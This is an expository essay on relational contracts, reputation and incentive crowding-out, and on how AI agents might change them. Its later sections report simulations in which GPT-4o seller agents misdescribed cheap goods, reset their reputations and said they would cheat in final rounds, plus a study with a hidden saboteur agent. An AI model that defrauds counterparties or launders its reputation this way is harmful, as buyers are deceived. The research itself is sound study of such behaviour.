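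In *Reciprocal Exchange*, Kranton (1996) made the outside option depend on what everyone else does. People in her model either exchange favours with one partner they know well or buy and sell for money among strangers. A partner saves them from searching but can supply only one thing. The market offers variety, and searching it gets easier as more people use it. Anyone who gives up a partner for the market therefore makes the market slightly more attractive to others, which makes their partnerships slightly harder to enforce.

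In a version of the model where newcomers choose whichever way of trading did better in the previous period, the whole economy ends up trading either through the market or with regular partners. The outcome depends on how large the market was at the start, and it can be the worse of the two. When one good substitutes easily for another, people would be better off with partners, but a market that starts out large enough destroys the partnerships. Partnerships can also crowd out a market that would serve people better. Kranton describes how people in Cairo used personal connections to find jobs and subsidised goods because these were hard to get anonymously. This was partly because so many people used connections.

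Her example of a market destroying reciprocity is the !Kung, a foraging people of the Kalahari. According to the anthropologist John Yellen, they shared the meat from large kills and exchanged gifts such as knives over long periods. After the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them, they began to hoard goods instead. They moved their hearths indoors and stopped building their huts facing one another, apparently so that neighbours could not see what they had. The story fits the model, but the !Kung also gained access to unfamiliar goods and took up farming in the same period, so we can't tell from it how much of the change came from better outside options.

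### What people do when they can trade elsewhere

In a laboratory market, experimenters can change the outside option while holding everything else fixed. In the experiment reported in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr 2004), a seller agreed a price with a buyer and then chose what quality to deliver. A companion paper, *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr 2004), sets out the payoffs. The buyer earned ten times the quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, minus the price. Quality 10 cost the seller 18 and quality 1 cost nothing, so delivering quality 1 instead of 10 saved the seller 18 and cost the buyer 90. The market ran for 15 rounds, and players kept the same identification numbers, so a buyer could return to a seller who had treated him well.

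When nobody enforced quality, the market broke up into pairs who kept dealing with each other. In the successful pairs, buyers paid generously and sellers delivered high quality from the start. When the experimenters enforced the agreed quality, long-term relationships disappeared, and traders no longer cared whom they dealt with. Formal enforcement displaced informal enforcement, as Baker and colleagues' theory implies. No real contract is enforced perfectly, but these were, so the players lost nothing from the change.

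Sellers outnumbered buyers in that market, so a seller who lost a buyer risked having nobody to trade with. For the companion paper, Brown and colleagues reversed the balance, with ten buyers for seven sellers. A seller who cheated could now expect another offer, and only the buyer he had cheated would know what he had done. Yet quality did not fall, contrary to the theory so far, and the market as a whole performed just as well as before. Brown and colleagues explain that a buyer can keep a sought-after seller honest by paying him more than he would get elsewhere, which raises v along with u.

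The size of the stakes probably mattered too. A pair trading at full quality shared up to 77 more per round than if they had not traded, while the most a seller could gain by cheating was 18. With a gap that large, u can rise a long way before the seller breaks the promise. The bakery's margins on cardboard boxes are unlikely to be as large.

Field studies tend to find that competition does weaken these promises. Brown and colleagues cite research finding that firms in Vietnam gave less informal credit to customers who had other suppliers, and that young and small firms in the United States got less bank credit as banking became more competitive. In *Long-Term Relationships and the Spot Market*, Harris and Nguyen (2023) cite Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria's study of Rwandan coffee mills as evidence that competition can hamper relationships.

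According to Harris and Nguyen, an earlier study by Macchiavello and Morjaria used the condition, along with movements in the spot price (the price for immediate sale to anyone), to put bounds on the value of relationships in the Kenyan rose trade. Suppose a grower could earn an extra 20 by selling this week's roses on the spot market but sends them to her regular buyer anyway. If she is acting in her own interest, the relationship must be worth at least 20 to her.

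### Software and broken promises in American trucking

American trucking shows repeated dealing in more detail, because software already handles much of the relationship and records what each side does. A company with goods to move, called the shipper, holds an auction for each route. The winning trucking company, or carrier, becomes its first choice for a year or two at a fixed rate per mile. The contract does not fix the number of loads, and the carrier can refuse any load without legal consequences. When a load comes up, the shipper's software offers it to the first-choice carrier, then to the others on its list in order until one accepts. On one day in June 2018, two carriers turned down a load, the first at $1.60 a mile and the second at $1.44, before a third took it at $1.72.

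Harris and Nguyen analysed about 1.2 million loads that 54 shippers offered to some 2,000 carriers between 2015 and 2019. In these data, the gain from cheating can be measured as the difference between the spot rate and the contract rate. Spot rates started below contract rates but had climbed well above them by 2018, and carriers refused far more loads when spot rates were high. Over the whole period, carriers with their own trucks accepted 70.3% of the loads for which they were the shipper's first choice.

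Shippers punish refusals by moving the carrier down the list, and a demoted carrier hardly ever gets its place back. Harris and Nguyen's later article, *Long-Term Relationships in the US Truckload Freight Industry* (2025), found that the threat of demotion, together with the prospect of future profit, makes carriers cooperate more. The threat works less well when carriers have very good alternatives. In *Great expectations*, Acocella et al. (2024) found that long-term relationships did less to stop carriers rejecting loads when trucks were scarce. Their data included the pandemic surge in demand, according to FreightWaves' *Great expectations or paper rates?*.

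The refusals and demotions are measured, but Harris and Nguyen had to model the market to estimate what the relationships are worth. They estimate that dealing within a relationship brings shippers an average premium of 58% over a spot transaction, and carriers 10%. The relationships achieve 44% of the gains they could if nobody behaved opportunistically. The spot market does the most damage to poorly matched pairs, since they have the least to lose by parting.

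The model also quantifies Kranton's other effect, in which relationships make the market worse for everyone outside them. Doubling the number of spot loads on a route would save as much in search costs as a 29% fall in operating costs would save. However, when Harris and Nguyen simulated abolishing the relationships and moving every load to one large exchange, they found a loss equal to about a quarter of the median operating cost, because shippers and carriers who suit each other would lose the benefits of working together.

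About 80% of the industry's volume still moves within long-term relationships, even though online boards list loads that anyone can take and digital platforms match trucks to loads in real time. Easier search has evidently not ended these relationships so far. But the shipper's software mostly passes on offers and keeps records. It doesn't look for a better deal on every load, which an AI agent could do.

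### Cheaper search and harder bargaining

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching and comparing much easier, as do Hadfield and Koh. That would raise u in the bakery example. Kranton had already noted in 1996 that better communications could widen a buyer's choice of suppliers and make each supplier less willing to invest in anything useful only to that buyer. The box supplier might not pay for a cutting tool shaped for the bakery's cake boxes if the bakery's agent could switch to another supplier next week.

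Shahidi and colleagues offer predictions from economic theory rather than measurements, and they are unsure how far the effect will go. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same goods converge, but this mostly did not happen. Sellers made their prices hard to compare, and where products differed, easier search sometimes raised prices because buyers found the version they liked best.

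Agents can also congest a market. Shahidi and colleagues mention firms that now receive several times as many job applications because applying takes so little effort. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (Kiesling 2026) describes a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which universal use of agents cut welfare by 88% through congestion. Introducing a price mechanism recovered most of the gains. A bakery that received more quotes than it could sort might value its old supplier more than before.

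Agents could also lower v by bargaining harder. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent loses very little by waiting, so it can start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead and hold out for longer than a person would. But the supplier has promises to keep too, such as not using thinner cardboard when nobody is checking, so the condition also has to hold for him. Suppose he also gets 10 a month from the relationship, has an outside option of 5 and could gain 30 by cheating. If the bakery's agent bargains his share down to 7, his future loss from cheating falls from 45 to 18. The bakery saves 3 a month, but the supplier now gains more by cheating than he loses. The successful pairs in Brown and colleagues' market shared their gains generously, which an agent scored on price would try to avoid.

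Better search can also strengthen a relationship by finding the buyer a well-suited partner. Harris and Nguyen's estimates imply that such matches are the hardest for the spot market to break. An agent that searched widely once, settled on a good supplier and then mostly stopped looking would raise v without changing u much. Whether it stops looking depends on its instructions, and its principal may see no reason to switch off a search that costs almost nothing.

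### The size of the temptation

The gain from cheating changes from day to day. In trucking it depends on the spot rate, and a busy dispatcher will miss some of the moments when breaking a promise would be most profitable. An AI agent that watches prices constantly would notice all of them, so it could keep its promises on most days and still break them on the few days when the other side needed them most.

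Contracts can reduce the temptation by tying the agreed price to the market price. Harris and Nguyen simulated trucking contracts whose rate follows the spot rate and found that the benefits from relationships rose by 11% to 28%. Losses in the spot market offset most of that gain, because stronger relationships made that market thinner and costlier to search. The market as a whole gained only when demand was high.

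Software could also divide trade into smaller pieces. If placing an order costs almost nothing, the bakery can order twice a month instead of once, which halves what it can gain from one false claim. In the failing case, where u = 7 and δ = 0.9 a month, switching to half-month periods makes G 15, v − u 1.5 and δ about 0.95. The future loss is still nearly 28, well above 15, so the bakery does better by keeping the smaller promise. This advantage disappears if the bakery can save up its false claims and make them all in one month.

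Easy search can even help people keep promises they would otherwise break through bad luck. A carrier whose truck breaks down might still deliver if it could find another truck quickly. Acocella et al. found that brokers, who arrange transport using other companies' trucks, coped better with difficult demand than carriers who own theirs, partly because brokers can draw on a larger pool of trucks. An agent working for the box supplier could cover a shortage by buying boxes from a competitor, which would reduce the supplier's margin but get the bakery its holiday order.

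### Memory, detection and patience

The basic condition assumes that cheating is always caught. If the supplier catches only six false claims in ten, the bakery's expected loss at u = 5 falls from 45 to 27, which is less than it gains by cheating. An agent that caught nine in ten by checking photographs and delivery records would raise the expected loss to 40.5, and the promise would hold again. At u = 7, though, the loss is only 27 even with perfect detection, so better detection can't make the promise hold.

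How quickly the supplier notices cheating matters for a similar reason. If he takes two months, the bakery can cheat twice before he leaves. In today's money it gains 30 + 27 = 57, while its future loss, which now starts a month later, is 40.5, so cheating pays. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to monitor many sources continuously and to spot discrepancies that would take a person hours to uncover. That could help in trucking, where Harris and Nguyen find that a shipper cannot tell whether a carrier that refused a load really had no truck available. A shipper who could tell would not have to demote carriers for bad luck.

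But facts that software can easily detect may also become easy to prove, and traders can then put them in a formal contract. Baker and colleagues' result applies here. If the contract becomes good enough to use with strangers, the agent's closer monitoring of a supplier also makes that supplier easier to replace.

Memory should also favour relationships, because an agent's records can pass to its replacement, while much of what a purchasing manager knows about a supplier is lost when she retires. Patience is harder to predict. Software does not age or depend on a year-end bonus, so an agent could in principle give the distant future more weight than any employee does. In practice its δ comes from the objective, and for an agent scored on this quarter's margin, like the one in the storm, δ is zero once the quarter ends.

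The chance that a relationship will end anyway reduces δ just as interest does. With interest at 1% a month and a 5% chance each month that the bakery will drop him for reasons unrelated to his conduct, the supplier's δ is 0.95/1.01, or about 0.94. If the bakery's agent puts the contract out to tender so often that the chance rises to 20%, his δ falls to about 0.79. With v − u = 5, his future loss from cheating drops from 79 to 19. Even if the bakery never switched, the frequent tenders would be enough to make the supplier careless.

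### Pricing agents that ask too much

An agent can also damage a relationship through the offers it makes. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that estimates what a product is worth to the buyer and names a price. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and sets a cap, the highest price that still leaves its principal a chosen share of the value. Whenever the seller asks for more than the cap and the buyer can tell who made the offer, the "relationship distance" between them grows. It grows even if the buyer refuses, because the buyer has seen that the seller was willing to take advantage.

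The model divides the seller's profit on later sales by the distance, which starts at 1. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the product is worth between 1 and 3, and each unit of overcharging adds 1.5 to the distance. An offer 0.4 above the cap therefore raises the distance from 1 to 1.6 and cuts the profit on the next sale by 37.5%. If the seller then stops overcharging, 78% of the added distance remains after each period, so the penalty fades slowly. A seller's agent with a low δ accepts this loss and charges a high price that only the keenest buyers will pay. With a high δ, it charges a price that all buyers accept. At values in between, its choice depends on how much distance it has already added.

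Two agents can also offend each other by following the same fair rule. Suppose both principals want the buyer to keep 20% of the value. The seller's agent thinks the product is worth 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth 90 and will pay no more than 72. They fail to trade, and the buyer's agent may blame the seller for asking 8 too much, even though the seller kept his promise. Evidence for the seller's estimate might persuade the buyer's agent to raise its limit.

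Xie's paper has no data on AI agents and assumes that a high offer does damage, but it cites two field experiments on human customers that make both sides of the trade-off plausible. Dubé and Misra estimated that personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut the total benefit to consumers by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers got a lower price. Anderson and Simester studied customers who had recently bought an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the firm's best customers.

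A buying agent might not react like those customers. If it remembers every overcharge and expects more, it could punish the seller for longer than a person would. If it only compares current prices, an overcharge won't stop it from returning, and the seller's agent has no reason not to overcharge it. The seller's restraint in Xie's model also disappears if he can trade under a new name whenever he likes, because a new name resets the distance to 1.

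## How reputation and networks punish cheating, and what they need when traders are software

Reputation deters cheating by making a cheat's outside option worse. When the bakery could get a benefit of 7 a month by buying elsewhere, losing its supplier cost it only 27, so a false claim worth 30 paid off. But that was if the next supplier knew nothing about the false claim. Suppose he has heard about it and wants cash in advance, so that buying elsewhere is worth only 5 a month. The future loss from cheating rises to 9 × (10 − 5) = 45, which is more than the claim is worth, so the bakery keeps its promise.

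This takes several steps, and any of them can fail. The supplier has to see that the claim was false and blame the bakery rather than a careless driver. He has to tell other suppliers, and they have to believe him. Finally, they have to treat the bakery worse, even though it never harmed them and can pay.

Suppose the supplier is certain to notice and leave. The other suppliers' reaction would cost the bakery an extra 18, so it will keep its promise if the chance of that reaction is at least one in six. For the others to react, someone must report the cheating, and they must believe the report and act on it. If each step happens half the time, the chance of a reaction is only one in eight, and cheating pays. Cheating also pays if the report takes two years to spread, even if everyone eventually believes it and acts on it, because the delay reduces the extra loss to 18 × 0.9²⁴, or about 1.4.

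### Merchants around the medieval Mediterranean

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants whose letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant might ship goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them at one price, report a lower one and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the traders prevented this by hiring one another as agents and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated any of them. He defends that account in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012).

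His theory also explains why a merchant in Tunisia would turn away a capable agent for cheating in Sicily. A known cheat expects few future commissions, so he has little to lose by cheating again, and an employer would have to pay him more to stay honest than an agent with a clean record. Merchants therefore punish the cheat by acting in their own interest, without anyone having to organise a boycott.

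Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, accept that this could work in theory but deny that the Maghribi traders did it. Part of the dispute concerns a letter written in 1055 by Abun ben Zedaka, a Jerusalem trader. He complained that anyone who merely mentioned "5 times 5" would be told that Abun had stolen a Maghribi gentleman's money. Greif holds that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie find rumours in only three towns, all within 315 miles of one another, and one correspondent who stopped writing. That correspondent was doing business with Abun again within four years. They also read the letter as showing that his accusers had gone to court.

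Greif replies that the word they take to mean a court of law could mean any hall where people gathered. He adds that Abun complained in another letter that nobody would go into business with him. Greif also quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg's conclusion that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping his associates or finding new ones. Goldberg (2012) describes these merchants as using both gossip and legal mechanisms.

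The critics' points about information are harder to answer. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died, so news of a dishonest agent could hardly have reached everyone quickly. People also disbelieved what they heard. One merchant told his partner that he would never have joined him "had I listened to what people say". And if an accused trader could regain his standing by paying compensation, as Greif suggested, others had a reason to accuse him falsely.

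Greif never claimed that the traders did without courts. He thinks courts helped the reputation system work by making cheating public and helping to define what counted as cheating. But by his count, the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones.

*Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019), which draws on more than 200 of the merchants' letters, offers a possible answer to the problem of distance. Bernstein describes dense clusters of traders in each town, joined by a smaller number of strong ties between towns. People in a cluster can compare and judge stories, and the ties between towns carry the important ones further, so not everybody has to know everything. This shows how reputation might have worked over long distances, though not how often it did. In their published article,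 *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements. The evidence for local damage to a bad agent's business is therefore much better than the evidence for a boycott across the Mediterranean.

### Diamonds and dresses

New York's diamond dealers used arbitration to deal with doubtful rumours. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how members of the dealers' club agreed to take disputes to its own arbitrators, who kept a case private if the loser paid what he owed. If he did not, the club posted his name and picture where members would see them and informed diamond exchanges abroad. Other dealers could therefore act on refusals to pay that the club had confirmed, and honest dealers were less exposed to competitors' gossip.

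Such a system can decay for reasons unrelated to AI. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, the legal scholar Barak Richman reports that trust among diamond merchants has eroded in recent years and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Anyone who finds norms weakening in a market that has just adopted AI agents should therefore check whether the decline began before the adoption.

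Networks also spread good reports. The sociologist Brian Uzzi studied 23 clothing firms in New York for *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996). New partnerships often began when someone who knew both sides vouched for them, and close partners shared detailed information and solved production problems together. One manufacturer was moving its production to Asia, which would end its orders to local contractors. Its chief executive told his close partners in advance, and they kept up the quality of their work. He did not tell the contractors he had only a commercial relationship with, because he expected them to skimp. The close partners should have skimped too, according to the previous section's reasoning about last months.

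Uzzi then examined the ties of all the firms making better-quality dresses in the city. Firms that worked through close ties were more likely to survive than firms that dealt at arm's length, but past a certain level of closeness, the risk of failure rose again. A firm that depends on very few partners learns little from outside and can go under when one of them leaves. Such a firm might benefit from an AI agent that moved some of its orders to strangers.

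### What happened on the stock exchange floor

Stock exchanges automated earlier than most markets, and they keep precise records of what trading costs. On the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer called a specialist used to stand at a fixed place on the floor and quote prices for a stock to brokers who brought him orders. He worried mainly that a broker's client knew something he did not. If he bought shares just before bad news came out, he lost money, so he protected himself by charging everyone a wider margin. He could afford to charge less to a broker who had not taken advantage of him before.

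Robert Battalio, Andrew Ellul and Robert Jennings tested this in *Reputation Effects in Trading on the New York Stock Exchange* (2007), using occasions when the exchange moved a stock to another part of the floor. The specialist moved with the stock, but most of the brokers stayed behind. Trading costs rose around the move, and they rose more for stocks with a greater risk of trading against someone better informed and for stocks that lost more of their brokers. Brokers who followed the stock paid less than both those who stayed behind and those who started trading it after the move. The company, the specialist and the rules stayed the same, so this is unusually good evidence that familiarity lowers trading costs. Some of the effect may come from brokers' knowledge of the stock rather than the specialist's knowledge of them.

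Automation has not made trading more expensive overall. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), used the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automated quotes in 2003 to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading. For large stocks in particular, algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and reduced losses to better-informed traders. Fast software could evidently provide some of the protection that specialists had gained from remembering the people they traded with.

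The exchange temporarily closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic, when computers already handled most trading. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Rösch compared affected stocks with others over the same period and found that the closure increased trading costs, volatility and pricing errors. The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is most complicated. They interpret the results as evidence of the value of human expertise, so the closure is weaker evidence about reputation than the earlier moves across the floor.

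### Which steps are harder with software

Shares are standardised, and a clearing house guarantees each trade. An agent buying boxes for a bakery has neither protection, so being able to identify and avoid cheats matters more.

Software helps most by spreading reports faster. An agent could tell every box supplier in the country about a false claim within seconds, without the delay that troubled the Maghribi merchants. False reports would spread just as fast, and an agent could threaten to send one to extract a refund.

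Attribution becomes harder because a new name may cost almost nothing. In the example at the start of this section, a bad name costs the bakery 18 in future losses, so it will replace its name whenever a new one costs less. Agent Bazaar, a simulation described in a later section, includes sellers who do this. Suppliers can protect themselves by demanding cash in advance from every unknown customer, which makes a new name worth no more than a bad one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this defence in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) and pointed out that it means distrusting honest newcomers too.

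A supplier who knows which agent cheated him may still not know whether to blame the agent's model or its owner's instructions. Suppose fifty bakeries use agents built on the same language model, and one agent submits false claims. If the model is at fault, the other 49 agents deserve suspicion despite their clean records, because they share the model's tendencies. If the bakery's instructions are at fault, avoiding the other agents punishes bakeries that did nothing wrong. The owner could also replace the model and keep the agent's name, in which case the agent's record would describe how the old model behaved.

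Agents may also fail to report cheating. People warn each other about cheats partly because they are angry or enjoy telling the story. An agent scored on the price it pays gains nothing by warning its principal's competitors, and may even gain if they keep buying from a dishonest supplier. An agent that starts each negotiation without records of earlier ones also has nothing to report.

### Sellers who could start again

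*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a reputation system in a simulated online shop. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by the language model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds in each of five runs. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3, but a seller could advertise it as high-quality and charge $8. Cheating earned the seller $6 a unit instead of $4 and left the buyer with a product worth only $4 to them. Buyers learned the true quality after paying, then gave a thumbs up or down. The sellers' instructions made total profit their sole objective.

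Between rounds, the researchers asked sellers what they would do in hypothetical situations, offering two possible answers to each question. All the sellers said they would sell low-quality goods if it were the final round and their reputation were about to be deleted. In 63% of answers, they said they would discard a bad record and start again, and in 43% they said they would cheat at the outset, before buyers knew anything about them. The question about starting again told sellers that they had already committed fraud, whether or not they had. During the rounds, sellers did reset their reputations about eleven times per simulation, using an option that the researchers had provided, and 26% of the units they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality.

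People do some of this too. Lei and colleagues cite research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site.

The fraud rate is hard to interpret because the last step in the chain was missing. Every unit that sellers listed found a buyer, so bad ratings didn't reduce their sales. A seller who cheated on every unit could make $54 a round, compared with $16 for selling only high-quality goods, honestly described. Yet the agents told the truth most of the time, and in a second set of simulations only about 13% of the units sold were misdescribed. The agents may have learned this honesty from human writing, or they may have been protecting their ratings because the instructions said a higher rating might attract more buyers. The researchers also encouraged accurate reporting by asking buyers to rate honestly for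 the benefit of other buyers.

In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and win the deposit if the claim was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. Misdescribed sales fell from about 46 to 14 per simulation, buyers' total benefit nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. The deposit does not rely on gossip or future business, so it works in the final round and against a seller with a new name. But it requires a fact that someone can check, so it would be hard to apply to a supplier's promise to find room for a rush order.

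### Agents that know whom to trust

A second experiment kept the agents' identities fixed and tested whether they learn from experience. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate issues such as budget and location for twenty projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the hidden goal of making every negotiation fail. After each project, each agent rated its trust in each of the others from 0 to 1, and carried only these scores into the next project.

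By the fifth project in the main setting, the agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy in at least 82% of assessments under every scoring method. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores in proposals and votes, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast, from 45.5% to 68.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately on some measures but gained much less. The same instructions with uninformative scores produced no reliable gain, so the agents needed both informative scores and instructions for using them.

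The agents avoided those they distrusted but made too little use of those they trusted. Many negotiations collapsed because an honest agent held out for better terms and voted with the saboteur against a deal that every honest party could have accepted. The agent rarely noticed that its vote was decisive. This is a problem for reputation in any market, because a good reputation is worth protecting only if it brings better treatment. If the bakery's agent knows that the box supplier is honest but offers him neither more orders nor easier terms, it gives him no reason to stay honest.

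A cheat can keep a middling reputation score when few agents report its bad behaviour. The simplest form of one scoring method in the study turns r good reports and s bad ones into a score of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A trader with two good reports and eight bad ones scores 3/12 = 0.25, while a newcomer with no reports scores 0.5. Sarker and colleagues found that agents reported the saboteur's bad behaviour far less than the others' good behaviour, so the saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a newcomer's. Each agent could still rank it last among the four others it knew, but in an open market it would have looked much like an honest newcomer.

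Recording what agents do may be more useful than asking for their opinions of each other. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 a psychological questionnaire about trust in another agent and tested how they behaved towards it. The models' answers had little relation to their behaviour, or even a strongly negative one. The models were also easier to persuade with the same arguments after friendly small talk. All three models have since been superseded, but the results are a reason to base ratings on late deliveries and rejected claims rather than on agents' impressions.

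### Proving who an agent works for

When agents can easily change names, the usual remedy is to tie each one to a person or firm that cannot easily disappear. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes doing this by extending the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the principal, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the principal has allowed the agent to do. The counterparty can check all three before trading. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. A customer signs a digital record of what an agent may buy and on what conditions, and a shop or bank can later check whether the purchase complied.

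With such credentials, the bakery could change its software every week and still keep its record, good or bad. Suppliers could blame the bakery for its agent's conduct, much as they would for a human buyer's, without working out whether the model or the instructions had caused the trouble. The bakery would then have a reason to supervise its agent. A later section on liability discusses whether the bakery should have to pay for the harm. A signed record of each sale would also make it harder to post reviews of purchases that never happened.

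A persistent identity for a company's agent gives little protection if someone can set up a new company for a small fee. Strict registration checks keep out more cheats but also exclude small traders without the right documents. A single permanent identity also lets all of a customer's counterparties pool their records of what the customer buys.

Even a perfect identity is no guide to its owner's conduct until others have dealt with that owner and reported what happened. Authorisation is even less informative. If the bakery's agent claims a refund for 200 crushed boxes, its credentials can prove that the bakery allowed it to make claims of that size, but the supplier still has to find out whether the boxes were crushed.

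## How explicit incentives can crowd out the wish to behave well

A deposit that a seller forfeits for lying gives him a reason to be honest, but many sellers already have other reasons. The box supplier may pack carefully because he takes pride in his work or likes the bakery's owner. A reward, fine or control might simply add to such motives. An incentive crowds them out if it makes people less willing to act well for its own sake, and crowds them in if it makes people more willing. Either could happen when AI agents put explicit prices on things that traders used to do out of goodwill.

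### Paid blood and late parents

The British social scientist Richard Titmuss made the idea well known in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). Britain relied on unpaid blood donors, while blood banks in the United States paid many of theirs. Titmuss argued that payment made people less willing to give blood out of concern for strangers, and that it attracted donors who had a reason to hide their illnesses. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, recall that he persuaded few economists, because he had little hard evidence that payment weakens generosity and economists then had little evidence that generosity affected behaviour much.

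The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, which they added to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. Twelve weeks later they cancelled the fine without explanation.

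Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. The average rose to 16.4 while the fine was in force and to 18.7 in the four weeks after its removal. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9.2 and then 8.3 over the same periods. The fine roughly doubled late pick-ups, and removing it did not bring them back down, at least within four weeks.

The usual explanation, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise it, is that the fine worked like a price for the teacher's extra time, so parents no longer felt guilty about taking it. The fine also cost little more than a babysitter would have, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

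Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. The parents' contract gave the opening hours but did not cover lateness, so parents had to guess whether the centre would, for example, expel their child if they were late too often. Once the centre posted a fine, they had reason to think that a fine was the worst it would do, and they still had reason to think so after the fine was removed. The study has no data on what parents felt, so it can't show how much of the change came from a loss of guilt rather than fear.

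Both could matter in the box trade. Suppose the supplier must pay 30 in overtime to deliver on time on a busy day. He has always paid it, because he would be ashamed to let the bakery down and doesn't know how angry the owner would be. If the bakery's agent starts charging 20 for each late delivery, he knows that being late will cost him 20, which is less than the overtime. A charge of 50 would probably keep him punctual. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise suppose that a very large fine would have brought every parent in on time.

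### Bad news about the task or the person

An incentive can also make people think worse of what they are being asked to do. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed about 300 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for storing nuclear waste. Of those surveyed, 50.8% said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers added an offer of compensation, of $2,175 to $6,525 a year per resident, acceptance fell to 24.6%. They then made a higher offer to everyone who had refused, and only one person accepted.

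Residents might have inferred from the offer of money that the store was more dangerous than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found little sign of this in the answers and concluded that the offer had displaced a sense of civic duty. But the offer was hypothetical, and some people may have wanted to show the interviewer that they could not be bought.

The bad news may instead be about whoever sets the incentive. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one player, in effect a worker, 120 points and let him decide how many to give up. The other player, in effect his employer, received two points for each one he gave up, and could either leave him free to choose or impose a minimum of 10. Workers gave up an average of 23 points when left free and 17.5 when the employer imposed the minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of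 distrust. A minimum of 20 left the employer better off, because it got more out of selfish workers than the offended ones held back.

Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach studied fines in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003). An investor could send up to 10 units to a trustee and say how much he wanted back. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. In one version, the investor could threaten a fine of 4 if she returned less than he asked. Trustees returned the smallest share when the investor threatened the fine, the largest when he could have threatened it but chose not to, and a share in between when no fine was available. Threats did the most harm when the investor's demand looked greedy, and they did not reduce cooperation when the demand was fair.

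In that experiment, leaving an available fine unused did more good than having no fine, because the investor had visibly decided to trust. The bakery's owner gets the same benefit when she waives a penalty that her contract allows, unless the supplier thinks her software cannot collect penalties.

### When a reward spoils the credit for a good deed

People also do good deeds partly to show that they are generous, and a reward makes the deed worse evidence of that. If donors receive $50 for giving blood, nobody can tell whether a donor cares about patients or wanted the money. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), turned this into a model. Each person in it chooses how much to contribute to something that benefits others, and contributes

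a = (v_a + v_y·y)/k + μ_a·ρ(y) − μ_y·χ(y).

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the amount the person contributes, and y is the reward for each unit.
- v_a is how much she values contributing for its own sake, and v_y is how much she values money.
- k sets how quickly contributing becomes a burden. The total burden is ka²/2.
- μ_a is how much she wants to look generous, and μ_y is how much she minds looking greedy.
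- ρ(y) measures how strongly other people take a larger contribution as a sign of generosity, and χ(y) how strongly they take it as a sign of greed.

The first term is the ordinary effect of incentives, which always grows with the reward. The other two are the effect on her image. If generous people are as fond of money as others, then ρ(y) = 1/(1 + θ²y²), where θ is how much people differ in their love of money relative to how much they differ in generosity. With no reward, ρ is 1 and she gets full credit, but ρ falls towards zero as the reward grows.

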